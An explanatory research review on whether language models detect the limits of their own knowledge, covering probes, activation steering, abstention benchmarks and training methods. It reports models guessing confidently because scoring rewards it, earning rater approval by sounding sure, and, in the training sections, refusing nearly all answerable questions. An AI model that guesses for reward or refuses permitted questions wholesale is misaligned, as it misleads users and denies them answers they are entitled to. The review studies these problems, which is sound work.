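When a language model gives a wrong answer, it may have had no internal signal that distinguished the question from ones it could answer. It may also have had such a signal that its stated confidence didn't reflect, or it may have registered some doubt and answered anyway. Test scores can't show which of these happened, but researchers can look inside many models, which they can't do with human experts.

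### Reading and altering a model's activations

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. To find out whether they carry some piece of information, researchers often train a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict it:

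p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the information is there, but the model may not be using it. To test that, researchers change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently:

h′ = h + αv

The direction v is a pattern of activations associated with, say, high confidence, and α sets how hard to push. Researchers call this steering.

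Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, used probes to test whether models distinguish names they have seen in training from names they haven't. They chose the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because all of them were trained on public text that anyone can search. They took real people, companies and products from Wikipedia and had another model invent similar names. In samples they checked, the typical real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in the training text, depending on the type of fact, and the typical invented name appeared no more than twice.

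The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real name than to a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probes scored above 0.9 on models with more than 2 billion parameters, and did better than guessing even on the smallest models. They worked best on layers just before the middle of the model, well before it produces its answer.

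This shows that the models register whether a name is familiar, but not whether they know the fact in question. For example, the training data could include a cyclist's name in many race results but not his birthplace.

### Familiar names that switch off a refusal

Ferrando and colleagues (2024) went further in *Do I Know This Entity?* by altering the signal. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. These directions often correspond to things a person can recognize. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, some directions were active when the prompt named a film, song, city or athlete the model could recall facts about, and others were active when the prompt named one it couldn't.

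Steering the chat version of the model along these directions could make it refuse questions about known subjects or invent facts about unknown ones. The directions for unknown subjects also weakened the parts of the model that look up a subject's attributes, such as the team an athlete plays for.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model refuses to answer questions by default, but features (directions with recognizable meanings) that respond to known entities suppress the refusal. The model therefore doesn't have to detect its own ignorance to decline a question about something unfamiliar.

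This arrangement works when the name and the fact are both unknown, but it can fail when only the fact is unknown. For example, if someone asks for the title of a paper by a well-known scientist whose papers the model can't recall, the familiar name suppresses the refusal. The model may then produce a plausible title for a paper the scientist never wrote.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* gives an example of familiarity without correct knowledge. When asked in Arabic about the Eiffel Tower, Gemma 2 2B confidently placed it in Dubai. Steering the recognition features still worked, even though the information they controlled was wrong.

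These findings look a lot like cue familiarity in people. The directions for unknown subjects weakened the lookup of facts in Gemma, much as an unfamiliar subject discourages people from searching their memory. A well-known scientist is familiar to the model in the way that lung disease is familiar to a cardiologist, while an invented name is more like climate modeling.

The likeness between people and models is limited. Researchers can change the signal in a model directly, without changing the question, but in people they can only infer it from responses. A person who feels that she knows an answer can also remind herself that she has never studied the subject, and none of these experiments shows a model correcting a false sense of familiarity in that way. Developers also add the refusal. The Pythia models were not trained to decline questions, but they still distinguished familiar names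 from unfamiliar ones.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Recognizing a name is only one possible source of doubt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's confidence in a particular answer affects whether it abstains. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 difficult factual questions, each with four options. A typical question was who received a certain engineering award in 2010.

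At first the models had to answer every question. The researchers measured confidence by the probability that a model gave to its chosen option, after a correction called temperature scaling:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

The model's probabilities come from a score for each option, and dividing the scores by a number τ greater than 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers used separate questions to choose τ so that the probabilities matched the share of correct answers. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1, which means its raw probabilities were far too extreme.

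The models then saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain. This is close to Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure with the two passes in the opposite order. The less confident GPT-4o had been in its original answer, the more likely it was to abstain. The fitted curve was:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty)

GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and its chance of answering rose gradually with confidence. By this curve, it would decline roughly a quarter of questions at 97% confidence and answer roughly a quarter at 57%.

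The figures for GPT-4o also show how much abstaining helped:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Could abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |
| If it had abstained at random | 27.6% | 15.8% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions and avoided about 63% of its errors, only slightly more than the 57% it would be expected to avoid by declining at random. The faculty internists in Friedman's study wanted help about as often and did somewhat better.

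GPT-4o's confidence was a much better indicator of whether it would be right than its abstentions were. On a separate set of questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. With a signal that good, answering only the 43% of questions on which it was most confident should have left GPT-4o with a few errors per hundred questions instead of 13. Most of its failure to avoid errors therefore came from how it used its confidence. The instructions may have contributed, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option when every question had one.

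### Changing confidence directly

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence causes abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B. They averaged the model's activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, and subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Because all the answers were correct, the difference did not simply reflect success and failure. They then added the resulting direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model worked on 500 other questions.

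Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the questions. The strongest steering toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. A statistical breakdown attributed about 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

Part of the Gemma result may be circular, because the researchers chose the high- and low-confidence questions by comparing Gemma's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The direction may therefore contain a tendency to pick the fifth option, as well as confidence in the answer. The link between GPT-4o's original confidence and its later abstentions avoids this problem, because the researchers measured that confidence without offering the option to abstain.

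The steering also shows that Gemma's confidence strongly influenced whether it answered but was a poor guide to whether it would be right. When steered toward low confidence, Gemma answered more cautiously and was right on 59.2% of the questions it still answered. When steered toward high confidence, it answered nearly everything and was right on 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore right about half the time, not much less often than the cautious ones.

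The researchers also told the models how confident they had to be before answering. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it was as likely to abstain as to answer was roughly:

T = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

For questions on which GPT-4o's measured confidence was 80%, this gives a threshold of about 46%. GPT-4o abstained half the time on these questions even when it was told to answer if it was more than 46% sure. It responded to the instruction but was much more cautious than the instruction required. If someone deployed it with a threshold of 90%, it would abstain far more often than they had asked.

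### What models state about their confidence

In these experiments, confidence was a probability that the researchers calculated. Users never see that number, only what a model writes, so Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten descriptions, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

Stated confidence correlated only moderately with calculated confidence (about 0.3 to 0.4) and was worse than calculated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models, stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for calculated confidence.

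A probe of Gemma's activations just before it answered could account for 58% of the variation in calculated confidence and 39% of the variation in stated confidence, and the parts it accounted for were largely separate. Stated confidence seems to reflect some real information in the model but leave much of it out.

Gemma's activations at the end of the question, before it had read the options, predicted almost nothing about either kind of confidence. This is closer to Koriat's accessibility account, in which confidence comes from the candidate answers, than to cue familiarity, which depends on the question alone. The test format may explain this, since a model can hardly be confident in an option it hasn't seen. Gemma's activations also distinguished right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.59.

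### Specific answers about unknown people

A person who doesn't know where Allan Peiper was born, but knows that he is an Australian cyclist, can say he was probably born in Australia instead of refusing to answer. Srinivas and colleagues call this a Gricean retreat, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that cooperative speakers try to be informative but don't assert what they lack grounds for. A physician who says "something is wrong with your lungs, but I can't tell you what" does the same. This is an example of graceful degradation, because the listener still learns something true.

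The Pythia models' activations indicated whether a name was familiar and predicted whether the model was about to give a specific answer ("Victoria") or a general one ("a region in his country"). The models therefore had the information they would need to answer more generally about unfamiliar people. But the two models whose answers the researchers examined gave overwhelmingly specific answers about real and invented people alike.

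The researchers tested whether models give wrong specific answers only because they can't change course after starting one. They compared the probabilities the models assigned to wrong specific answers and correct general ones that were already written out. The larger models still assigned higher probabilities to the specific answers, while the smaller ones favored the general answers. Adding background about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers, even when the person was invented. The cardiologist runs a similar risk when a lung patient's file is full of details she recognizes.

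These results are weak evidence about current chat models. Pythia models only continue text, and in an encyclopedia the words "was born in" are nearly always followed by a specific place. Imitating such writing therefore means naming a place even when the person is unfamiliar. The study does show that a signal of unfamiliarity doesn't make a model cautious unless something connects the two, as the default refusal does in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

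### Faulty questions and the model's own ignorance

Most tests of abstention use questions that nobody could answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 of them from 20 datasets. Some rest on false assumptions, some have no known answer, and others leave out something essential. For example, one asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.

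AbstentionBench tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are all now well out of date. The models were good at declining to answer questions with no known answer, but poor at declining most other kinds of unanswerable question, and larger models were hardly better than small ones. Training models to reason step by step reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on. Giving the models more room to reason generally improved their accuracy on answerable problems but further reduced their abstention on unanswerable ones.

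Sometimes a model's written reasoning expressed doubt about missing information, but its final answer was still definite. In those cases, the model resembled a physician who privately suspects that a case is beyond her but treats the patient anyway.

Noticing that a dog's weight is missing, however, is different from noticing that one doesn't know enough about dogs. The early expert systems could detect a missing test result but not a missing rule. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell the two apart. They gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions and let them answer, attribute their uncertainty to the question ("Data Uncertain") or attribute it to their own limits ("Model Uncertain"). If a model couldn't get an answerable question right, the correct response was "Model Uncertain".

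The researchers scored each kind of blame with an F1 score, which combines precision P (how often the model was right to use a label) with recall R (how many of the relevant questions it gave that label):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They adjusted for the different numbers of faulty and failed questions. A model that blamed the question every time would therefore have a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for a score of 66.7. That makes a useful baseline for the results:

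| | Knowledge: faulty question | Knowledge: own limits | Reasoning: faulty question | Reasoning: own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blaming the question | 66.7 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.8 | 4.0 | 73.1 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.0 | 29.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.8 | 48.9 | 60.2 | 89.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 82.5 | 86.6 |

Qwen3-8B's score of 69.8 is barely above the baseline, though Ren and colleagues describe it as respectable. The models' scores for recognizing their own limits are more informative and vary widely. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate of the 18 models on both kinds of task but was poor at recognizing gaps in its knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 answered far fewer of the knowledge questions correctly but was much better at attributing failures to its own limits.

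Reasoning had mixed effects. At all five sizes of Qwen3, the version that reasons at length was worse at recognizing its own limits on mathematical problems. At the largest size, the score fell from 84.8 to zero. But on knowledge questions, three of the five improved, one hardly changed and one got worse. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained to solve hard problems learn to treat problems as solvable, and attribute failure to the question when they can't find a solution. That would explain the mathematics results better than the knowledge results, where the extra reasoning may give a model time to detect that it lacks the answer.

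A model may be unsure because the question is faulty or because it lacks the knowledge to answer, and these call for different actions. It should ask the user what they meant in the first case, and look the answer up or pass the question to someone else in the second. If it mistakes its own lack of knowledge for a faulty question, the user ends up rewriting a question that was already clear.

### Whether "I don't know" is only a phrase

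A sceptic could accept all these scores and still deny that any model registers its ignorance. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often answer certain kinds of question with "I don't know", and developers then train them on more examples of when to decline. A model could learn from this to give that answer to questions about the distant future or obscure officials, in which case it would be classifying the question rather than reporting anything about itself.

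Some measures of abstention can't distinguish a model that registers that it does not know from one that has only learned which questions call for an expression of uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) compared models' responses with reference sentences that express uncertainty, and scored GPT-4 at 75.47% and people at 84.93%. Either kind of model could have earned GPT-4's score.

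The wording of the instructions also matters more than one would expect if abstaining simply reflected a lack of knowledge. With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o in the threshold experiment, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time at most thresholds. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma always abstain when the threshold was 100%, though its knowledge was presumably the same under both prompts.

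If the sceptic is right, features of the question should predict abstention better than the model's confidence does. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o and found that confidence affected abstention about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its topic, or how easily relevant information could be found on Wikipedia. Their measure of topic kept only 23% of the variation in meaning between questions, though, so they could have missed a subtler pattern.

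Steering is stronger evidence against the sceptic because it changes the model's activations while leaving the question unchanged. If the words of the question alone determined the response, moving the activations along a direction that tracks confidence or recognition shouldn't turn answers into refusals, but it did in both Gemma models. The confidence experiment may be circular, but this is less of a problem for Ferrando and colleagues, who derived their directions from whether the model recognized a subject rather than whether it refused to answer.

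"I don't know" can be a learned phrase and still depend on an inner state. People also learn the phrase from others, and it becomes a report when the right condition prompts them to use it. In these models, the condition seems to be low confidence or an unfamiliar name, neither of which is the same as ignorance. Steering could make a model refuse to answer questions about things it knew, so its refusal reflected its inner state but wrongly implied that it lacked the knowledge.

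The evidence comes from multiple-choice answers and fairly small models, because researchers can steer a model only if they have access to its activations. It also doesn't help with errors that produce no doubt. Liu and colleagues cite research in which models consistently stated falsehoods with high certainty, across models and tasks. A model that has learned something false is in the same position as Han and Dunning's mistaken experts.

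## Whether models can be trained to act on the signal

Language models often register that an answer is doubtful and give it anyway. *Detecting the Knowledge Frontier* (Dazeley and Kang, 2004) addressed a similar problem in expert systems. It described a program that warned its user when a case seemed to lie beyond its rules.

### A rule-based system that predicted its own errors

The program arranged its rules in a tree. A case started at the root and passed down every branch whose rule it satisfied, so it could reach several conclusions. When the program got a case wrong, a human expert added a rule that separated that case from earlier ones. This worked well, but the expert had to check every case to find the few errors.

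To reduce the checking, Dazeley and Kang used a small neural network to give each case a confidence rating based on the combination of rules the case had reached. The network learned from the expert's reactions, giving a high rating when the expert left a conclusion unchanged. The program issued a warning if a case took an unusual set of paths through the tree.

In a preliminary test, the program warned of 97.7% of its errors, and its false warnings fell to 6.8% after 5,000 cases. A 1996 system by Paul Compton and colleagues, which compared each new case with stored ones, had caught about 92% of errors on its best dataset. But it warned on 17% of cases when only 2.6% were errors, so about six in seven warnings were false alarms.

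The 2004 test used random data and a simulated expert that checked every case, with or without a warning from the program. A real expert who relied on the warnings would check only the flagged cases, so the program would never receive corrections for the errors it had failed to flag. The warnings also depended entirely on which rules a case satisfied. If a patient with lung disease satisfied the same rules as patients with heart failure, the program would not issue a warning.

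### Why ordinary scoring teaches guessing

Developers judge language models largely by their scores on tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and never loses any. In an example from InfoQ (2025), a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty.

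Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. If p is the chance of being right, then:

Expected score for answering = p − c × (1 − p)

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above some threshold t, the tester should set c to t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and would guess 10 of the other 40 correctly. Under ordinary scoring, it gets 70 points if it guesses and 60 if it abstains. With a 3-point penalty for each wrong answer, it gets 70 − 90 = −20 points if it guesses and still gets 60 if it abstains.

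*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students guessing on a hard exam. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI or did the work there. In a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, they say the errors begin when models learn to predict text. A fact that appears only once in the training text leads to errors even if all of that text is true. Tests that count only right answers then give developers little reason to train the guessing away.

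*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. Whatever the threshold, a model then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right is above that threshold. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which seems to be a slip, since that penalty makes guessing worthwhile above 67%.) OpenAI's companion post, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty won't be enough, because models will keep learning to guess as long as the main tests reward it.

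Some tests, such as AA-Omniscience and ConfidenceBench, now penalize guessing or misplaced confidence, but OpenAI considered separate tests of this kind insufficient. Two months after OpenAI's paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reported that the vast majority of evaluations still marked answers simply as right or wrong. It also noted that people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones, so a model can earn rewards for sounding sure, much as Yurkiewicz says medical students do.

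### Fine-tuning a model to judge its own answers

A developer can also reward good self-monitoring directly. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. They rewarded each pair of responses as follows:

| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
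| Right answer | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 1 |

The reward for right answers is meant to keep the model from earning reward without answering questions. When Park and colleagues rewarded only the match between the two responses, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything, which made its claims of ignorance always accurate.

The method, an evolution strategy, makes many copies of a model with small random changes to the parameters. It scores every copy, shifts the original toward the changes that scored best, and repeats. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts a model one response at a time, this method can reward a copy for how well two separate responses fit together.

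Park and colleagues measured the result with a statistic from signal detection theory:

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

H is the share of the model's right answers that come with a claim to know the answer, and F is the same share for its wrong answers. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that the claims don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a d′ of 1 is moderately good.

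Training raised d′ from 0.20 to 0.93 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model. That is about the same as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two far more capable models that have since been superseded. Qwen's accuracy hardly changed, at about 42%. The published figures imply that it said it didn't know for 50% of the questions it got wrong before training, and for 77% afterwards. For the questions it got right, the rate was 42% both before and after.

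Those final figures are very close to those for faculty internists in Friedman's study, who would have sought help an estimated 74% of the time when wrong and 46% when right. The internists had much harder problems, so this doesn't make the model their equal, but the comparison gives an idea of what "moderately good" means.

Other kinds of training helped less. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of the correct "yes" or "no", raised d′ to 0.40. Two common forms of reinforcement learning raised it to 0.31 and 0.70.

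Park and colleagues also tried a method designed to improve calibration. It cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 80.4% to 7.8%, but raised d′ only to 0.43. The model had mostly learned to be less confident overall rather than to pick out its errors. Murphy's formula captures this difference by separating calibration from resolution.

R-Tuning, a method that trains a model to abstain, raised the score on its designers' own measure from 14.7% to 92.8%. But when Park and colleagues asked the model whether it knew the answers, d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24, so it answered yes slightly more often on questions it got wrong than on those it got right. A model can evidently learn to abstain well in one format without being able to report what it doesn't know in another.

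### Rewarding hesitation, and the problem of refusing too much

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Know More, Know Clearer*, used reinforcement learning to change a model's confidence while it answers. A model chooses each token from a range of possibilities, and its entropy measures how evenly it spreads its probability among them. Low entropy means that the model strongly favors one continuation. Chen and colleagues added this term to the quantity that training tries to minimize:

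Calibration loss = average of α × entropy

The value of α is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong, so training makes the model more decisive when right and more hesitant when wrong.

When the method was combined with extra training on facts, Qwen2.5-7B attempted 63.4% of the answerable questions in a test that also included unanswerable ones. Its success at recognizing the unanswerable questions rose by 12.2% compared with the original model.

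One of the methods they compared it with fine-tunes a model on labels showing whether its answers were right. The resulting model rejected 98.2% of the unanswerable questions, but also 98.0% of the answerable ones. It had learned to refuse nearly everything, so its refusals were almost no help in identifying the unanswerable questions.

Even the better model refused more than a third of the answerable questions. Some of those refusals may have been justified, since a small model may be unable to answer a question even if it has an answer. Finding out how many were justified would have required asking the questions again with refusals not allowed.

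Refusing everything can be sensible if errors do serious harm and someone else can take over, but it makes the model useless to anyone who has nobody else to ask.

### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

Training requires access to a model's parameters, which most users don't have. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to get the same result with instructions alone. They asked models to state their confidence and gave them five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. They also told the models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 1, and "I don't know" would earn 0.4. The points existed only in the prompt and didn't change the model's parameters.

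Zong and colleagues then made the models guess at the questions they had declined to answer. On PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, this showed how many errors abstaining had prevented and how many right answers it had lost.

| Model | Answered | Wrong, as a share of those answered | Share of errors withheld | Share of right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, ordinary prompt | 97% | 53% | 5% | 1% |
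| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordinary prompt | 100% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 50% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 96% | 68% | 5% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 20% |

The models withheld wrong answers much more often than right ones, so they weren't refusing at random. Just telling a model to say "I don't know" when unsure had less predictable effects. With that instruction, Llama answered only 0.2% of the questions.

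Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved the targeting of abstentions by an average of 28.7% over the best alternative, which was to rank answers by stated confidence and withhold the least confident. They report improvements of about 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini, but GPT-5 mini did about 8% worse.

The models also fell well short of the best strategy under the announced scores. With those scores, answering is better than refusing only if p − (1 − p) is greater than 0.4, where p is the chance of being right, so p must be above 70%. A model that followed this rule accurately would be wrong on less than 30% of the questions it answered, but all three were wrong more often than that. They would have averaged 0.34, 0.37 and 0.21 points per question, in the order of the table, compared with 0.4 for refusing every question.

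Zong and colleagues also tried extreme scores with GPT-5 mini, apparently without the five principles. The last column of this table gives the share of questions it answered, worked out from the rates they published:

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% |
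| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never pays | 43% |

Making the penalty for an error a hundred times as large had almost no effect. Offering 40 points for abstaining had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions when no answer could earn more than 1 point. The model seems to have used the scores as a cue for how cautious to be, rather than calculating when answering would score better than abstaining. This is a problem for the proposal to print penalties in test instructions, at least for models that developers haven't trained to respond to them.

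### Abstention in medicine

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and a set of clinical reasoning questions. In some versions, they used another model to remove a detail essential to the answer. In some versions, they also added an option to abstain.

They measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which lists enough of the options to include the right one at least 90% of the time. A longer list means the model is less sure. Adding the option to abstain lengthened the lists much more than removing the essential detail did. This suggests that the models responded more to the available choices than to what was missing from the case, although an extra option could lengthen the list simply because there is one more option to include. Larger models were little better at abstaining than smaller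 ones, and letting Qwen models reason at length made them slightly less likely to abstain.

Human reviewers then judged that abstaining was right for 77.6% of a sample of questions with details removed. The model abstained in only 13.2% of those cases. When it did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71.4% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily but often fails to abstain when it should.

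The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first is doubtful. Random abstentions would have been correct about 77.6% of the time, more often than this model's were. The percentages also exactly match a sample of 49 questions in which 38 called for abstention and the model abstained on seven, five of them correctly. If the sample was that small, it can't show whether the model's abstentions were better than chance.

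Like the AbstentionBench question about the dog's medicine, these questions tested whether the models detected missing information, not whether they detected the limits of their own knowledge.

Another approach is to let several models discuss a case and see whether they agree, but they may all share the same false belief. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) therefore proposes deciding whether to abstain based on how the models came to agree over several rounds of discussion.

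### Whether abstention carries over to unfamiliar fields

A model trained to abstain may do so well only on the kinds of questions it trained on, just as a cardiologist may recognize her limits only in cardiology. Park and colleagues offer the most encouraging evidence that the ability carries over to other questions. They trained models on one set of English trivia questions, then tested them on other material without further training.

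In Qwen2.5 1.5B, d′ rose on the other three trivia sets, from 0.30 to 1.12 on FreebaseQA, from 0.19 to 0.79 on NQ Open and from 0.39 to 0.66 on WebQuestions. It also rose in Chinese, Korean and Spanish, but only by between 0.14 and 0.21.

However, a higher d′ doesn't guarantee that a model will warn of more errors, because the model may also become readier to claim knowledge. The published scores make it possible to work out how often the model said it didn't know:

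| | Errors, before training | Errors, after training | Right answers, before training | Right answers, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (used for training) | 50% | 77% | 42% | 42% |
| NQ Open | 55% | 80% | 47% | 52% |
| WebQuestions | 66% | 53% | 50% | 28% |

On NQ Open, the improvement carried over almost completely. On WebQuestions, the model became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it also claimed to know far more of the answers, so it flagged fewer errors than before training.

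A developer could correct the threshold by testing the model on questions with known answers from the new field. But someone would first have to recognize that the field was new, and a user who asks about heart failure and then about lung disease may not tell the model that the subject has changed.

Park and colleagues also tested whether the model was relying only on how familiar the questions were. They taught it the answers to half of a set of questions about fictional events, which it could not have encountered before. After the training in self-monitoring, d′ on these questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65.

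They take this as evidence that the model was not relying on familiarity. The result rules out familiarity from the model's original training, but they had just given the model half of the questions with their answers. A model that marked every familiar question as one it could answer would have done well. A harder test would first give the model some of the questions without their answers, as Schunn and colleagues did with people.

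Other research is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues in which models learned to give well-calibrated confidence, but the skill generalized only when they were trained on several tasks. They also cite early evidence that a model's skill at judging its own answers, relative to its ability, varies by subject. Park and colleagues note that an earlier attempt at supervised fine-tuning produced gains only on the kinds of tasks used in training.

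Nearly all the successful transfer was between sets of short factual questions. None of these studies trained a model to abstain in one medical specialty and then tested it in a neighboring one, which would have familiar vocabulary but unfamiliar answers.

People can improve their self-monitoring too. Liu and colleagues cite research in which training or experience improved people's judgments of their own performance, including in children as young as three. Feedback also helped the medical students and specialists in Nederhand's study, though it did not test specialists outside their own field. People also seem to learn from their results more readily than models do. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which language models had trouble adjusting their confidence after a task to reflect how well they had done. The study did not find the same problem in people.

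But a warning can make people more cautious without making them more discerning, as it did when Atir and colleagues told participants that some terms would be fake. Similarly, some models learned to refuse more often without learning which questions to refuse.

Psychologists still disagree about whether people have one general ability to judge their own thinking or separate abilities for different subjects. If the abilities are separate, feedback on heart cases may not help a cardiologist much in recognizing a lung case that is beyond her.
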